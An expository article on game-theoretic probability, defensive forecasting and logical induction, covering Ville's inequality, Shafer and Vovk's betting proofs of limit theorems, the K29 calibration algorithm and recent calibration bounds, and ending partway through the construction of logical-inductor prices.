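# Game-theoretic probability, defensive forecasting and logical induction

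## Probability as a betting game, from Ville (1939) to the books of 2001 and 2019

Game-theoretic probability uses betting as the foundation of probability. A probability is a price at which someone may bet, and a forecaster's probabilities fail when a bettor grows rich on them without risking bankruptcy. Most textbooks instead follow the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who in 1933 treated probability as a measure, a rule that assigns a size between 0 and 1 to sets of possible outcomes. The French mathematician Jean Ville (1910–1988) worked out the central idea of the game-theoretic approach in 1939. Glenn Shafer, a statistician at Rutgers University, and Vladimir Vovk, a computer scientist at Royal Holloway, University of London, built a general theory on it in two books, published in 2001 and 2019.

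In a 2005 conference paper, Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer used the same kind of game to produce forecasts as well as to test them, a method called defensive forecasting. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues applied a similar idea, called logical induction, to unproved mathematical statements. Vanessa Kosoy applied a similar idea in 2017 to environments that a forecaster only partly understands.

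### Prices and stakes

A problem that Blaise Pascal solved in the seventeenth century shows how a probability can be a price. In the version in *The Game-Theoretic Framework for Probability* (Shafer, 2006), Peter and Paul are playing for 100 dollars but have to stop early. Each point is an even contest, and Peter needs one more point to win while Paul needs two. If Paul won the next point, the two would be level and his position would be worth 50 dollars; if he lost it, he would have nothing. An even bet that returns 50 dollars or nothing costs 25, so Paul should get 25 dollars. That is the fair price of a ticket that pays 100 dollars if Paul wins, and dividing the price by the payoff gives his probability of winning, 1/4.

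Shafer and Vovk turn such prices into a test. In *Probability and Finance as a Game* (2001), the opening chapter of their first book, they imagine a scientist, Skeptic, who bets pretend money at the prices that a theory or a forecaster offers. Forecaster sets the prices and Reality decides what happens. Everyone sees every move. The simplest version has only two possible outcomes, 0 and 1 (dry or rain, say), and Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, a paper that they first posted online in 2004 and published in 2005, set it out as follows. Skeptic begins with capital K₀ = 1, and in each round n:

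1. Forecaster announces pₙ, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability that the outcome will be 1.
2. Skeptic chooses a stake sₙ, which may be positive or negative.
3. Reality announces the outcome yₙ, either 0 or 1.
4. Skeptic's capital becomes Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

The stake sₙ is the number of tickets Skeptic buys, each of which costs pₙ and pays 1 if the outcome is 1. If Forecaster announces 0.3 and Skeptic buys two tickets for 0.6, Skeptic's capital rises by 1.4 if the outcome is 1 and falls by 0.6 if it is 0. A negative stake is a bet on 0. Skeptic must keep Kₙ from going below zero whatever Reality does, so sₙ can range only from −Kₙ₋₁/(1 − pₙ) to Kₙ₋₁/pₙ.

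### Capital as evidence

Shafer and Vovk (2002), in *On a Review by V. N. Tutubalin*, imagine a weather forecaster who has no time or money for real bets but tells the public that nobody could make much money at the odds on offer. If Skeptic has a strategy that would have turned 1 into 100 at those odds, that is strong evidence against the claim, and so against the forecasts, even if nobody placed a bet. The ban on bankruptcy is essential because a bettor with unlimited credit can double the stake after every loss until a win covers everything, and so come out ahead even when the forecasts are good.

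This requires more of Forecaster than coherence, the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti's condition that no system of bets is certain to win against the forecasts. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, describes a stronger property, agreement with reality, which means that an opponent who can only ever lose a tiny amount should not make a substantial gain. For example, a forecaster in the Sahara who announced a 0.5 chance of rain every morning would be coherent, but Skeptic would get rich within weeks by betting against rain.

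The game connects to ordinary probability when the forecasts come from a probability measure P over whole sequences of outcomes, so that each pₙ is the probability under P of a 1 given the outcomes so far. Skeptic then gains sₙ(1 − pₙ) with probability pₙ and loses sₙpₙ with probability 1 − pₙ, so the expected change in his capital is zero. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale, and Skeptic's capital is one that never goes negative.

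It follows that Skeptic is unlikely to get rich if P is right. Suppose he stops betting as soon as his capital reaches some target C, and let q be the probability that this ever happens. His expected capital cannot exceed the initial 1, and the successful cases alone contribute at least qC to it, so q is at most 1/C. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, applies to the highest capital he ever reaches, so it holds even if he watches the game and chooses when to stop. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, suggests reading the capital on a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for weighing evidence, where a value between 10 and about 32 is strong evidence and a value above 100 is decisive. The cut-offs are conventions, but by Ville's inequality a correct forecaster has at most a 1% chance of ever facing "decisive" evidence.

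Ville also proved the converse. In a standard statistical test, one picks an event of small probability in advance and rejects P if the event happens. For any event with probability below 1/C, Skeptic has a strategy that turns 1 into more than C if the event happens, again without risking bankruptcy. For example, three ones in a row from a fair coin have probability 1/8. If Skeptic bets everything he has on a 1 each time, his capital goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 when all three ones arrive, and otherwise he loses the 1 he started with. If the event has probability zero, there is a strategy that makes him infinitely rich when it occurs. Betting strategies therefore include every standard test, a property that Vovk and colleagues call universality.

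Richard von Mises's earlier attempt to define randomness through gambling lacked this property. His gambler could only select trials, and a sequence counted as random if the frequency of ones converged to the same value in every subsequence he selected. As Shafer and Vovk (2016) note in *Clarifications and Improvements*, the choice of a trial could depend on the outcomes before it but not on its own. Ville found that a sequence could meet von Mises's conditions and still break other laws of probability, among them the law of the iterated logarithm, which fixes how widely the running average fluctuates as it converges. A gambler who can also vary the size of the bet can detect such sequences. Skeptic can still select trials by betting nothing on the others.

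### The strong law of large numbers as a strategy

The strong law of large numbers is the clearest demonstration of the method. In this game, the law concerns the errors yᵢ − pᵢ, whose average should tend to zero. Kolmogorov's version allows exceptional sequences if their total probability is zero. Shafer and Vovk (2001), in *The Bounded Strong Law of Large Numbers*, state instead that for every sequence, either the average error tends to zero or Skeptic becomes infinitely rich.

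The strategy is to stake a fixed fraction of current capital. Choose a number ε between 0 and 0.5 and let sₙ = εKₙ₋₁. Each round then multiplies the capital by 1 + ε(yₙ − pₙ), which is never less than one half, so bankruptcy is impossible. After n rounds

Kₙ = (1 + ε(y₁ − p₁)) × … × (1 + ε(yₙ − pₙ)).

Suppose that the capital never exceeds some bound C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

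Σ ln(1 + ε(yᵢ − pᵢ)) ≤ ln C.

For any t between −0.5 and 0.5, ln(1 + t) is at least t − t². Putting t = ε(yᵢ − pᵢ) gives

ε Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) − ε² Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)² ≤ ln C.

No squared error exceeds 1, so the second sum is at most n. Moving it to the right and dividing by εn leaves

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) ≤ (ln C)/(εn) + ε.

The first term on the right shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. So unless Skeptic's capital grows without limit, the average error eventually stays below ε plus any positive margin, however small.

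To bring the limit down to zero, Skeptic splits the initial unit among infinitely many accounts and plays the same strategy in each with a smaller and smaller ε. No account can go negative, so if one grows without bound, the whole fortune does too. A second set of accounts, with negative stakes, handles forecasts that are too high.

Unbounded capital may still keep falling back between its peaks, so it need not tend to infinity. Shafer and Vovk solve this by running infinitely many copies of the strategy. The kth copy starts with 1/2ᵏ and stops betting once it has multiplied that sum by at least 2ᵏ, so it keeps at least one unit. If the original strategy's capital is unbounded, every copy eventually stops this way, and their total capital tends to infinity.

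To see how fast Skeptic's capital can grow, suppose Forecaster announces 0.5 every time, 60% of the outcomes are ones, and ε is 0.1. Each 1 multiplies the capital by 1.05 and each 0 by 0.95. After 1,000 rounds the capital is 1.05⁶⁰⁰ × 0.95⁴⁰⁰, or about 6,350. If the forecasts were right, the chance of the capital ever reaching that level would be at most 1 in 6,350. After the first 100 rounds, with the same share of ones, the capital would be only 2.4, which counts as hardly worth mentioning on Jeffreys's scale.

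With 55% ones the final figure would be about 43, and with exactly half it would be 0.29, so testing good forecasts loses money. The result also depends on the strategy. Staking with ε = 0.4 on the same 600 ones and 400 zeros would have produced more than 500 million. A Skeptic who did not know which way the forecasts erred, and so split the starting money equally between betting on ones and betting on zeros, would have finished with about 3,177. Capital measures the evidence that a particular bettor has found, so one bettor's poor result does not show that the forecasts are good.

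The argument does not assume that the outcomes are random or independent. Even if Reality knows Skeptic's strategy and chooses outcomes to defeat it, Reality cannot keep the average error away from zero without making Skeptic infinitely rich. Shafer and Vovk allow for such an opponent so that the general theory needs no assumption about how outcomes come about, and they do not suggest that the world is one. A separate hypothesis, that Skeptic will not get rich without risking bankruptcy, connects the theorem with the world. They call it the fundamental interpretative hypothesis and keep it outside the mathematics.

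### Upper probability and the forecasts actually made

Probabilities of events can also be defined from the game itself. The upper probability of an event is the least starting capital (strictly, the greatest lower bound of the starting capitals) from which Skeptic can be sure of having 1 if the event happens, without risking bankruptcy. Three ones in a row at a constant forecast of 0.5 have upper probability 1/8, because the strategy above turns 1/8 into 1.

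The word "upper" matters when Forecaster can announce anything. The event that the first outcome is 1 then has upper probability 1, since Forecaster might price the ticket at 1 and leave Skeptic no way to profit. The event that the first outcome is 0 also has upper probability 1, so the two add up to 2. But the event "Forecaster announces 0.1 or less and the outcome is 1" has upper probability 0.1, because at those prices a tenth of a unit buys at least one whole ticket. In the same terms, the strong law is the statement that the event that the average error fails to tend to zero has upper probability zero, whatever method Forecaster uses.

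In the 1980s the statistician A. Philip Dawid argued for the prequential principle, which holds that a forecaster should be judged by the forecasts issued and the outcomes observed, and not by what the forecaster would have announced in other circumstances. The betting game satisfies this principle automatically, as Shafer and Vovk point out, because Skeptic needs only the forecasts that Forecaster actually makes. This suits a weather forecaster who draws on weather maps, past mistakes and a constantly changing computer program. Such a forecaster has no probability measure over all future sequences of wet and dry days, and never works out what tomorrow's forecast would have been if today had been dry. Kolmogorov's framework requires such a measure before the daily figures can be treated as conditional probabilities.

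Sparse as it is, the game-theoretic framework agrees with the standard one about which events are improbable when outcomes are binary, as Vovk (2009) proved in *Prequential probability*. The standard counterpart of upper probability starts from a forecasting system, a rule that fixes a forecast after every possible string of past outcomes. Each system determines a probability measure and so gives the event a probability, and the counterpart is the least upper bound of these probabilities over all systems. This bound equals the game-theoretic upper probability for all Borel sets, a class wide enough to contain every event of practical interest, and for the wider class of analytic sets.

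One direction of the proof is short. Suppose Skeptic can turn a starting capital of a into at least 1 whenever the event happens. Skeptic's capital is a martingale under any forecasting system, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1 with probability at most a, and the event therefore has probability at most a. The other direction, that Skeptic needs no more than the supremum of the event's probabilities over all forecasting systems, requires much more advanced mathematics.

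### The two books and the case for measure theory

The 2001 book, *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!*, extended the treatment of the strong law to the other classical limit theorems, including the law of the iterated logarithm and the central limit theorem. The book also covers finance, because a trader at market prices is in Skeptic's position. Shafer and Vovk (2001) count it as an advantage that they proved these theorems without countable additivity, Kolmogorov's axiom extending the addition of probabilities to infinitely many events.

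*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (Shafer and Vovk, 2019) was meant as a second edition of the 2001 book but became a different book. According to Shafer (2019), in *Q&A for Glenn Shafer*, the 2001 book introduced probability games through concrete examples, and the 2019 book adds a general abstract theory, many more applications and a new treatment of finance in continuous time. It also contains purely game-theoretic proofs of standard results that Shafer and Vovk could not yet give in 2001. In the 2019 book, they call the result of fifteen more years of research a "mature view".

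The Moscow probabilist Valery Tutubalin (2001), in *Review of G. Shafer and V. Vovk "Probability and Finance"*, praised the first book highly but did not accept betting as a foundation for probability in general. He thought the idea suited markets, where money changes hands, but objected that nobody could bet on the errors of a physical measurement, because the true value is unknown and the bet can never be settled. Shafer and Vovk answered that Skeptic is a theoretical figure who may see what we cannot. If it makes sense to reason about an unknown true value, it makes sense to suppose that someone who knew it could not get rich by betting on the errors. That seems a fair answer, though in such a case the betting interpretation can explain an assumption but cannot test it.

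The more serious objection came from the probabilist Nick Bingham, who had read an early draft of the book. Shafer and Vovk (2001) reprint his critique in *Response to Nick Bingham's comments on an early draft of our book*. Bingham welcomed the theory but objected to the claims made against measure-theoretic probability. He argued that mathematicians need measure theory anyway, if only to integrate properly, and that anyone who knows it finds using measures as probabilities "natural and painless". He added that measure-theoretic probability had solved a vastly broader range of problems over several decades, and he called a challenge from so young a theory "rash verging upon suicidal".

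Shafer and Vovk withdrew their claim that they could do everything measure theorists do, and conceded that their framework adds little or nothing in fields far from gambling, such as ergodic theory (the study of the long-run averages of dynamical systems). They still held that theirs was the better foundation. They argued that it is more elementary and that it can handle processes such as physics experiments, where an experimenter's free choices have no probabilities. Their main mathematical argument was that the measure-theoretic limit theorems follow easily from the game-theoretic ones, but not vice versa.

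Vovk's own theorem of 2009 weakened that last argument. When the outcomes come from a finite set, the game-theoretic laws do follow from the measure-theoretic ones. But the betting strategies derived this way are very complex, according to the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers*, unlike those that the game-theoretic proofs construct directly. Bingham's point about breadth has also held up reasonably well, since by 2019 Shafer was describing the game-theoretic picture as "a complement, and sometimes an alternative" to the established theory. Its clearest advantage in the binary game is that its proofs supply simple, explicit strategies such as "stake a tenth of your capital". A forecaster who knows Skeptic's strategy can choose prices at which that strategy never gains, if the stakes vary continuously with the forecast.

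## Defensive forecasting, 2005: prices that a known betting strategy cannot beat

The usual standard for probability forecasts is calibration, or agreement between forecasts and frequencies. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration makes forecasts useful for planning. Höltgen (2026) points out in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that a planner can add up calibrated forecasts for a set of equally important events to learn how many will happen, though not which ones.

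In 1985 Dawid showed that no deterministic forecaster can be sure of calibration. Suppose that Reality sees each forecast and plays

yₙ = 1 if pₙ < 0.5, and yₙ = 0 otherwise.

The outcome is then 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. The forecasts below 0.5 are all too low and the others are all too high, so the errors within each group never cancel. Hiding the forecast from Reality does not help, because Reality could compute it by running the same algorithm. Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, adds that such a sequence looks computable, so some other algorithm could predict it perfectly.

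Vovk describes two "cheats" that get round the problem. The first is randomness, which Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra used in 1998. Forecaster draws his forecast at random, and Reality knows the odds of the draw but has to choose the outcome without seeing which forecast was drawn. The second is continuity, which means that Forecaster has to satisfy only bettors whose stakes change slightly when the forecast changes slightly. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, used this idea in 1976. Sham Kakade and Foster rediscovered it in 2004, as did Vovk, Takemura and Shafer.

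### The theorem and its proof

In the original game Forecaster moves before Skeptic. The 2005 paper reverses the order. At the start of round n Skeptic announces a continuous function Sₙ, which gives the stake Sₙ(p) that he will place at each possible forecast p. Forecaster then picks pₙ, Reality picks yₙ, and Skeptic's capital changes by Sₙ(pₙ)(yₙ − pₙ). The theorem is that Forecaster can always choose pₙ so that this change is zero or negative, whatever Reality does. The proof, which Vovk credits to Takemura, has three cases:

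- If Sₙ(p) = 0 for some p, Forecaster announces that p. Skeptic stakes nothing and his capital stays the same.
- If Sₙ is positive everywhere, Forecaster announces 1. Skeptic pays 1 for each ticket, and no ticket pays more than 1.
- If Sₙ is negative everywhere, Forecaster announces 0. Skeptic is now selling tickets for nothing.

A continuous function that takes both positive and negative values must pass through zero, so there are no other cases. The proof does not use the ban on bankruptcy.

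Defensive forecasting requires Skeptic's strategy to be continuous in the forecast. Against Dawid's Reality, a Skeptic who stakes +1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and −1 otherwise wins at least 0.5 in every round. His stake jumps from +1 to −1 without passing through zero, so Forecaster has no safe price. But the restriction is milder than it looks. The strategies that Shafer and Vovk constructed for the classical laws of probability are continuous, and Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability leads to a continuous strategy. Vovk also appeals to the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's principle that computable functions are continuous. A program given only finitely many decimal places of a forecast cannot always determine whether the forecast is below 0.5.

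With three or more possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities and Skeptic's stake is a list of numbers, so looking for a change of sign no longer works. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, instead uses a fixed-point theorem, by which certain maps of a set into itself leave some point unchanged. The map used here moves each forecast in the direction of Skeptic's stakes and, if the result is outside the set of possible forecasts, replaces it with the nearest point in the set. This map is continuous, so it leaves some forecast unchanged. At that forecast, the stakes either are all zero or point straight out of the set, and in both cases Skeptic gains nothing. The argument proves that a suitable forecast exists but does not show how to compute it.

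### From narrow bands to calibration

To get calibrated forecasts, Forecaster needs to play against a Skeptic who would profit from poor calibration. Take the strategy for the strong law, which stakes a fixed fraction ε of current capital, and confine it to forecasts near some value r. Let I be a continuous function that equals 1 at r and falls to 0 outside a narrow band around it. Skeptic's stake at the forecast p is now εI(p)Kₙ₋₁. The same algebra as before shows that if his capital never exceeds C, then

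Σ I(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) / Σ I(pᵢ) ≤ (ln C) / (ε Σ I(pᵢ)) + ε.

The left side is the average error of the forecasts in the band, weighted towards those near the centre. The first term on the right shrinks as more forecasts fall in the band.

Skeptic then divides his money among bands that cover the range from 0 to 1, with one account in each band betting on ones and another betting on zeros. A finite sum of continuous strategies is continuous, so the theorem applies and his total capital never rises above the initial 1. Suppose there are ten bands, and therefore 20 equal accounts. No account can go negative, so none can grow to more than 20 times its starting sum, and ln C is about 3. With ε = 0.02, once the weights I(pᵢ) in a band add up to 10,000, the average error there is at most 0.035 in either direction.

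This holds even against Dawid's Reality. Forecaster cannot settle below 0.5, because every outcome there is 1, or above 0.5, because every outcome there is 0. If Skeptic covers the range with narrower and narrower bands, the forecasts tend to 0.5. Suppose they alternate between 0.499 and 0.501. The outcome exceeds the first forecast by 0.501 and falls short of the second by 0.501, but a continuous function that varies slowly gives the two almost equal weight, so the errors cancel. Only an observer who can perfectly separate forecasts just below 0.5 from the rest will find anything wrong.

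In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) shows that the randomised method follows from the continuous one. For the earlier Skeptic, whose stake jumps from +1 to −1 at 0.5, Forecaster replaces the jump with a straight line that falls from +1 at 0.499 to −1 at 0.501. The smoothed stake is zero at 0.5, halfway between the two points, so Forecaster announces 0.499 or 0.501 with equal probability. Whichever outcome Reality picks before the draw, Skeptic's original strategy has an even chance of gaining 0.501 or losing 0.499. Its expected gain is 0.001, which Forecaster can make as small as he likes by moving the two points closer together.

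In Vovk's general theorem, Forecaster also bets against the random number generator. Skeptic can then grow rich only if Forecaster grows almost equally rich from these bets, which would discredit the generator rather than the forecasts. When there are only two possible outcomes, Forecaster never needs to choose between more than two forecasts, and these can be arbitrarily close together.

### The K29 algorithm

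Keeping track of all these accounts is cumbersome, so Vovk and colleagues simplify the strategy by letting ε shrink towards zero. Consider one band with function Iⱼ. Its two opposing accounts have by now multiplied their money by roughly 1 + εΣIⱼ(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) and 1 − εΣIⱼ(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ), where the sums run over past rounds. Their combined stake at p is therefore proportional to Iⱼ(p) times ΣIⱼ(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ). Adding up the bands gives

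Sₙ(p) = Σ k(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ), where k(p, pᵢ) = Σⱼ Iⱼ(p)Iⱼ(pᵢ).

The function k, called a kernel, measures how similar two forecasts are. If the bands are bell curves of standard deviation σ, packed densely and evenly between 0 and 1, then k(p, pᵢ) is roughly proportional to exp(−(p − pᵢ)²/(4σ²)). Forecaster announces a root of Sₙ. If there is none, he announces 1 or 0. In effect, he looks for a forecast near which his past forecasts have been, on balance, neither too low nor too high. The algorithm is called K29 after a proof of the weak law of large numbers that Kolmogorov published in 1929.

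Three rounds with σ = 0.1 show how this works:

1. There are no past errors, so S₁ is zero everywhere and any forecast will do. Forecaster announces 0.5 and the outcome is 1, an error of +0.5.
2. S₂(p) = 0.5 exp(−(p − 0.5)²/0.04), which is positive everywhere. Forecaster announces 1 and the outcome is 0, an error of −1.
3. S₃(p) = 0.5 exp(−(p − 0.5)²/0.04) − exp(−(p − 1)²/0.04). Setting this to zero and taking logarithms gives 0.75 − p = 0.04 ln 2, so Forecaster announces about 0.722.

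The third forecast is a little closer to 0.5 than to 1 because the error at 1 was twice as large.

Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, a survey of the field, give a short proof that such errors stay under control. Write the kernel as a product of vectors, k(p, p′) = Φ(p)·Φ(p′), and let Vₙ be the sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ)Φ(pᵢ) over the first n rounds. Expanding the square gives

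|Vₙ|² = |Vₙ₋₁|² + 2(yₙ − pₙ)Sₙ(pₙ) + (yₙ − pₙ)²k(pₙ, pₙ).

The middle term is twice Skeptic's gain, which Forecaster has made zero or negative. With the kernel used above, k(p, p) = 1, so |Vₙ|² grows by at most 1 per round and |Vₙ| is at most √n. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues note that one can therefore expect good calibration near a given value once far more than √n of the first n forecasts have fallen near it.

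Vovk and colleagues' 2005 paper uses a small simulation to compare K29 (σ = 0.01) with Laplace's rule, which forecasts (m + 1)/(n + 1) in round n if m of the earlier outcomes were ones. On 1,000 random bits, with zeros and ones equally likely, the two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable. Vovk and colleagues then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change and rose again after the second, with a pause around 0.5. Laplace's rule weights all past outcomes equally, so it would still forecast about 0.25 after the run of zeros and only about 0.5 at the end. The simulation used a single artificial sequence, so it doesn't establish how well K29 would do on real data.

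### Binned and smooth calibration error

Researchers measure the total calibration error after T rounds in two main ways. For the binned error, they group rounds that have exactly the same forecast, add up yᵢ − pᵢ within each group, and sum the absolute values of these totals. The smooth error is the largest value of Σ f(pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) over all functions f whose value and slope both stay between −1 and 1.

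Binned and smooth calibration errors can differ greatly, as Ji and Gu (2026) show in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*. If half the outcomes are ones, a constant forecast of 0.5 has a binned error of zero. Shifting each forecast by a different tiny amount puts every round in its own group. Over 1,000 rounds, this raises the binned error to about 500 but hardly changes the smooth error.

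Dawid's example rules out a good guarantee on binned error for deterministic forecasters, so the bounds below are for randomised ones. Foster and Vohra's method keeps the expected binned error to the order of T^(2/3). The exponent comes from balancing rounding error against random fluctuations. If Forecaster uses only N evenly spaced values, rounding adds an error of up to about 1/N per round, or T/N in total. With N groups of T/N rounds each, the fluctuations total about √(NT). The two are equal, at T^(2/3), when N is T^(1/3).

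A K29 forecaster can switch to such a grid by rounding at random. On a grid of tenths, for example, he would round 0.52 to 0.5 with probability 0.8 and to 0.6 with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.52.

The exponent 2/3 stood until 2025, when Yuval Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) then gave an efficient algorithm with such a bound. In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, proved the first explicit improvement, a bound of order T^0.662942288. Dagan and colleagues also showed that no forecaster can guarantee an error of lower order than T^0.54389, so the best possible exponent is still unknown.

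The best possible order for smooth error is √T. Perdomo and Recht show that a deterministic forecaster of the K29 type achieves it with a suitable kernel. In November 2026, Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can improve on this order, because Reality has a strategy that forces an expected smooth error of at least 9√T/155, or about 0.058√T. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, while T^(2/3) is 10,000.

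The lower bound is not obvious, because against fair coin tosses a forecaster can do far better than √T by slightly biasing each forecast to offset past errors. In Ji and Gu's construction, Reality makes a 1 more likely when the outcomes so far sum to more than the forecasts, and less likely when they sum to less. Forecaster then needs larger biases to offset the error, and these make its forecasts poorly calibrated. If the accumulated error reaches √T/3, Reality repeats one outcome until the end so that the error cannot shrink. The AI model GPT-6 Astra helped develop the proof under Ji and Gu's guidance.

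### What passing a test shows

A forecaster who can pass a test against any Reality does not need to know anything about Reality. For example, the strong-law strategy tests only average bias, and its stake does not depend on p, so Forecaster only ever needs to announce 0 or 1. When ε is very small, he announces 1 if the outcomes so far add up to more than the forecasts, and 0 if they add up to less. The two totals then never differ by more than 1. Vovk points out that Forecaster can halve this bound by starting with 0.5 and then repeating the previous outcome each time. This usually gives a smaller difference than forecasting with the true probabilities.

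Perdomo and Recht give a more extreme example. A forecaster has to name a level in each round so that the outcome is at or below that level in 90% of rounds. He can do this without looking at any data, by naming the highest possible value in nine rounds out of ten and the lowest possible value in the other.

Calibration is a harder test, but it has a similar weakness. If wet and dry days alternate, a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Vovk and colleagues address this by letting the tests depend on side information. Before each forecast, Reality announces some data xₙ, and the kernel now compares pairs of forecast and data. If xₙ includes yesterday's weather, Skeptic can get rich at a price of 0.5 by betting on rain after dry days and against it after wet ones. A defensive forecaster guarding against those bets must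 raise his forecasts after dry days and lower them after wet ones.

This answer is good but incomplete, because someone still has to choose the data and the tests. That choice can also make calibration harder to achieve. According to *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026), when forecasts must be calibrated within groups defined by side information, the best achievable worst-case error is about T^(2/3), although easier sequences allow better rates.

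Perdomo and Recht regard defensive forecasting as bookkeeping that corrects past mistakes, and they warn that the forecasts are "only as good as the baseline". For example, with a suitable kernel, Forecaster's total squared error exceeds that of the best linear rule chosen in hindsight by at most order √T. This guarantee is valuable if some linear rule predicts well, but no algorithm can guarantee in advance that one will.

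The baseline can be demanding, however. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) applies the method to boosting, which combines weak predictions into accurate ones. In each round, the algorithm finds a forecast at which a combination of two tests cannot gain. The first test checks whether the forecast errors correlate with the weak predictions, and the second checks whether they correlate with the forecasts themselves. Noarov and Roth deliberately require less than calibration, because calibration error shrinks too slowly for the rates they want.

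On any sequence, the algorithm's squared error comes close to that of the best weighted combination of weak predictors with weights of limited size. If the weak predictors also keep some advantage over guessing under every reweighting of the rounds that doesn't put too much weight on a few, the error can be made as small as desired. On four real data sets, the algorithm had the lowest squared error on two and came close to the best rival on the others. The algorithm maintains a single weak learner, while the rival boosting methods maintain 100 each and took 20 to 66 times as long per round. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends defensive forecasting from binary outcomes to generative models.

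Forecasts that pass their tests can still lead to bad decisions if the decisions influence Reality. In an example of Vovk's, a decision maker chooses 0 or 1 in each round and Reality copies the choice. His loss is 1 if both play 0 and 0 if both play 1, and it would be 2 if they differed. If he believes that Reality always plays 0, he will keep choosing 0 and losing 1, and every forecast will come true. He never discovers that he would have lost nothing by choosing 1, because the tests cover only what happened.

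Levin's 1976 work implies that Forecaster can in principle pass all tests at once, so he would not have to choose among them. As Vovk explains in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Kolmogorov's school constructed a universal test of randomness, and Levin proved that some probability measure passes it whatever the outcome. But this ideal forecaster is not computable, so any forecaster that runs on a computer has to guard against a smaller class of bettors.

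## Logical induction, 2016: prices for mathematical statements

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be certain of φ, even without computing the digit. A probability of 10% seems sensible, but it breaks the rules whether φ is true or false. Recognition of this problem goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

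De Finetti's coherence condition has the same problem. It protects a forecaster against every possible system of bets, including those of someone who has computed the digit. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, weakened the condition to cover only bettors with limited computing time. Their main result is that a computer program can set prices for all mathematical statements at once so that no such bettor makes unlimited money at limited risk.

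### The criterion

The outcomes in this game come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that adds to a finite list of proved statements each day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, and the list for day n gives each statement φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false.

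A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares. For each day, it gives the number of shares of each statement to buy as a continuous function of the prices up to and including that day's. A negative number means selling, as with Skeptic's stakes. A trader is polynomial-time if a program can write out its functions for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

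Skeptic always knows his capital, because Reality announces the outcome at the end of each round. A trader may hold shares in statements that nobody has settled, so Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in many "worlds", each of which labels every statement true or false. A world counts on day n if it treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly and makes everything on that day's list true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds that count on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

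For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the statement is proved, the trader could have lost 50 cents on every share bought so far. After that, every share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

A trader can also profit from statements that are never proved. Suppose it buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars total, and the deductive process later proves "φ or ψ". At least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars and the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit.

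The definition counts a trader's gains even if the trader may never collect them. Suppose the price of φ tends to zero although φ has no disproof. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 50 cents, another when it falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on. The trader never spends more than a dollar in total, but its holdings grow in value without limit in the worlds where φ is true, and the deductive process never rules out all of these worlds. The price that a logical inductor assigns to a statement therefore cannot tend to zero unless the statement is refutable.

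### Building the prices

The construction begins with a market maker that knows one trader's strategy for the day. For any list of prices V, let T(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the trader would buy at those prices. The market maker considers the map that replaces each price V(φ) with

max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))).

The map adds numbers of shares to prices, which has no economic meaning, but it is continuous and keeps every price between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it therefore leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only statements that cost 1 dollar and sells only statements that cost nothing, so it cannot profit in any world.

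A computer may be unable to write these prices down exactly, but it can search through all lists of fractions until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever world is true. Each check is finite because the day's strategy involves only finitely many statements, and continuity guarantees that the search succeeds. The trader's total gain then stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so the trader does not exploit the market.

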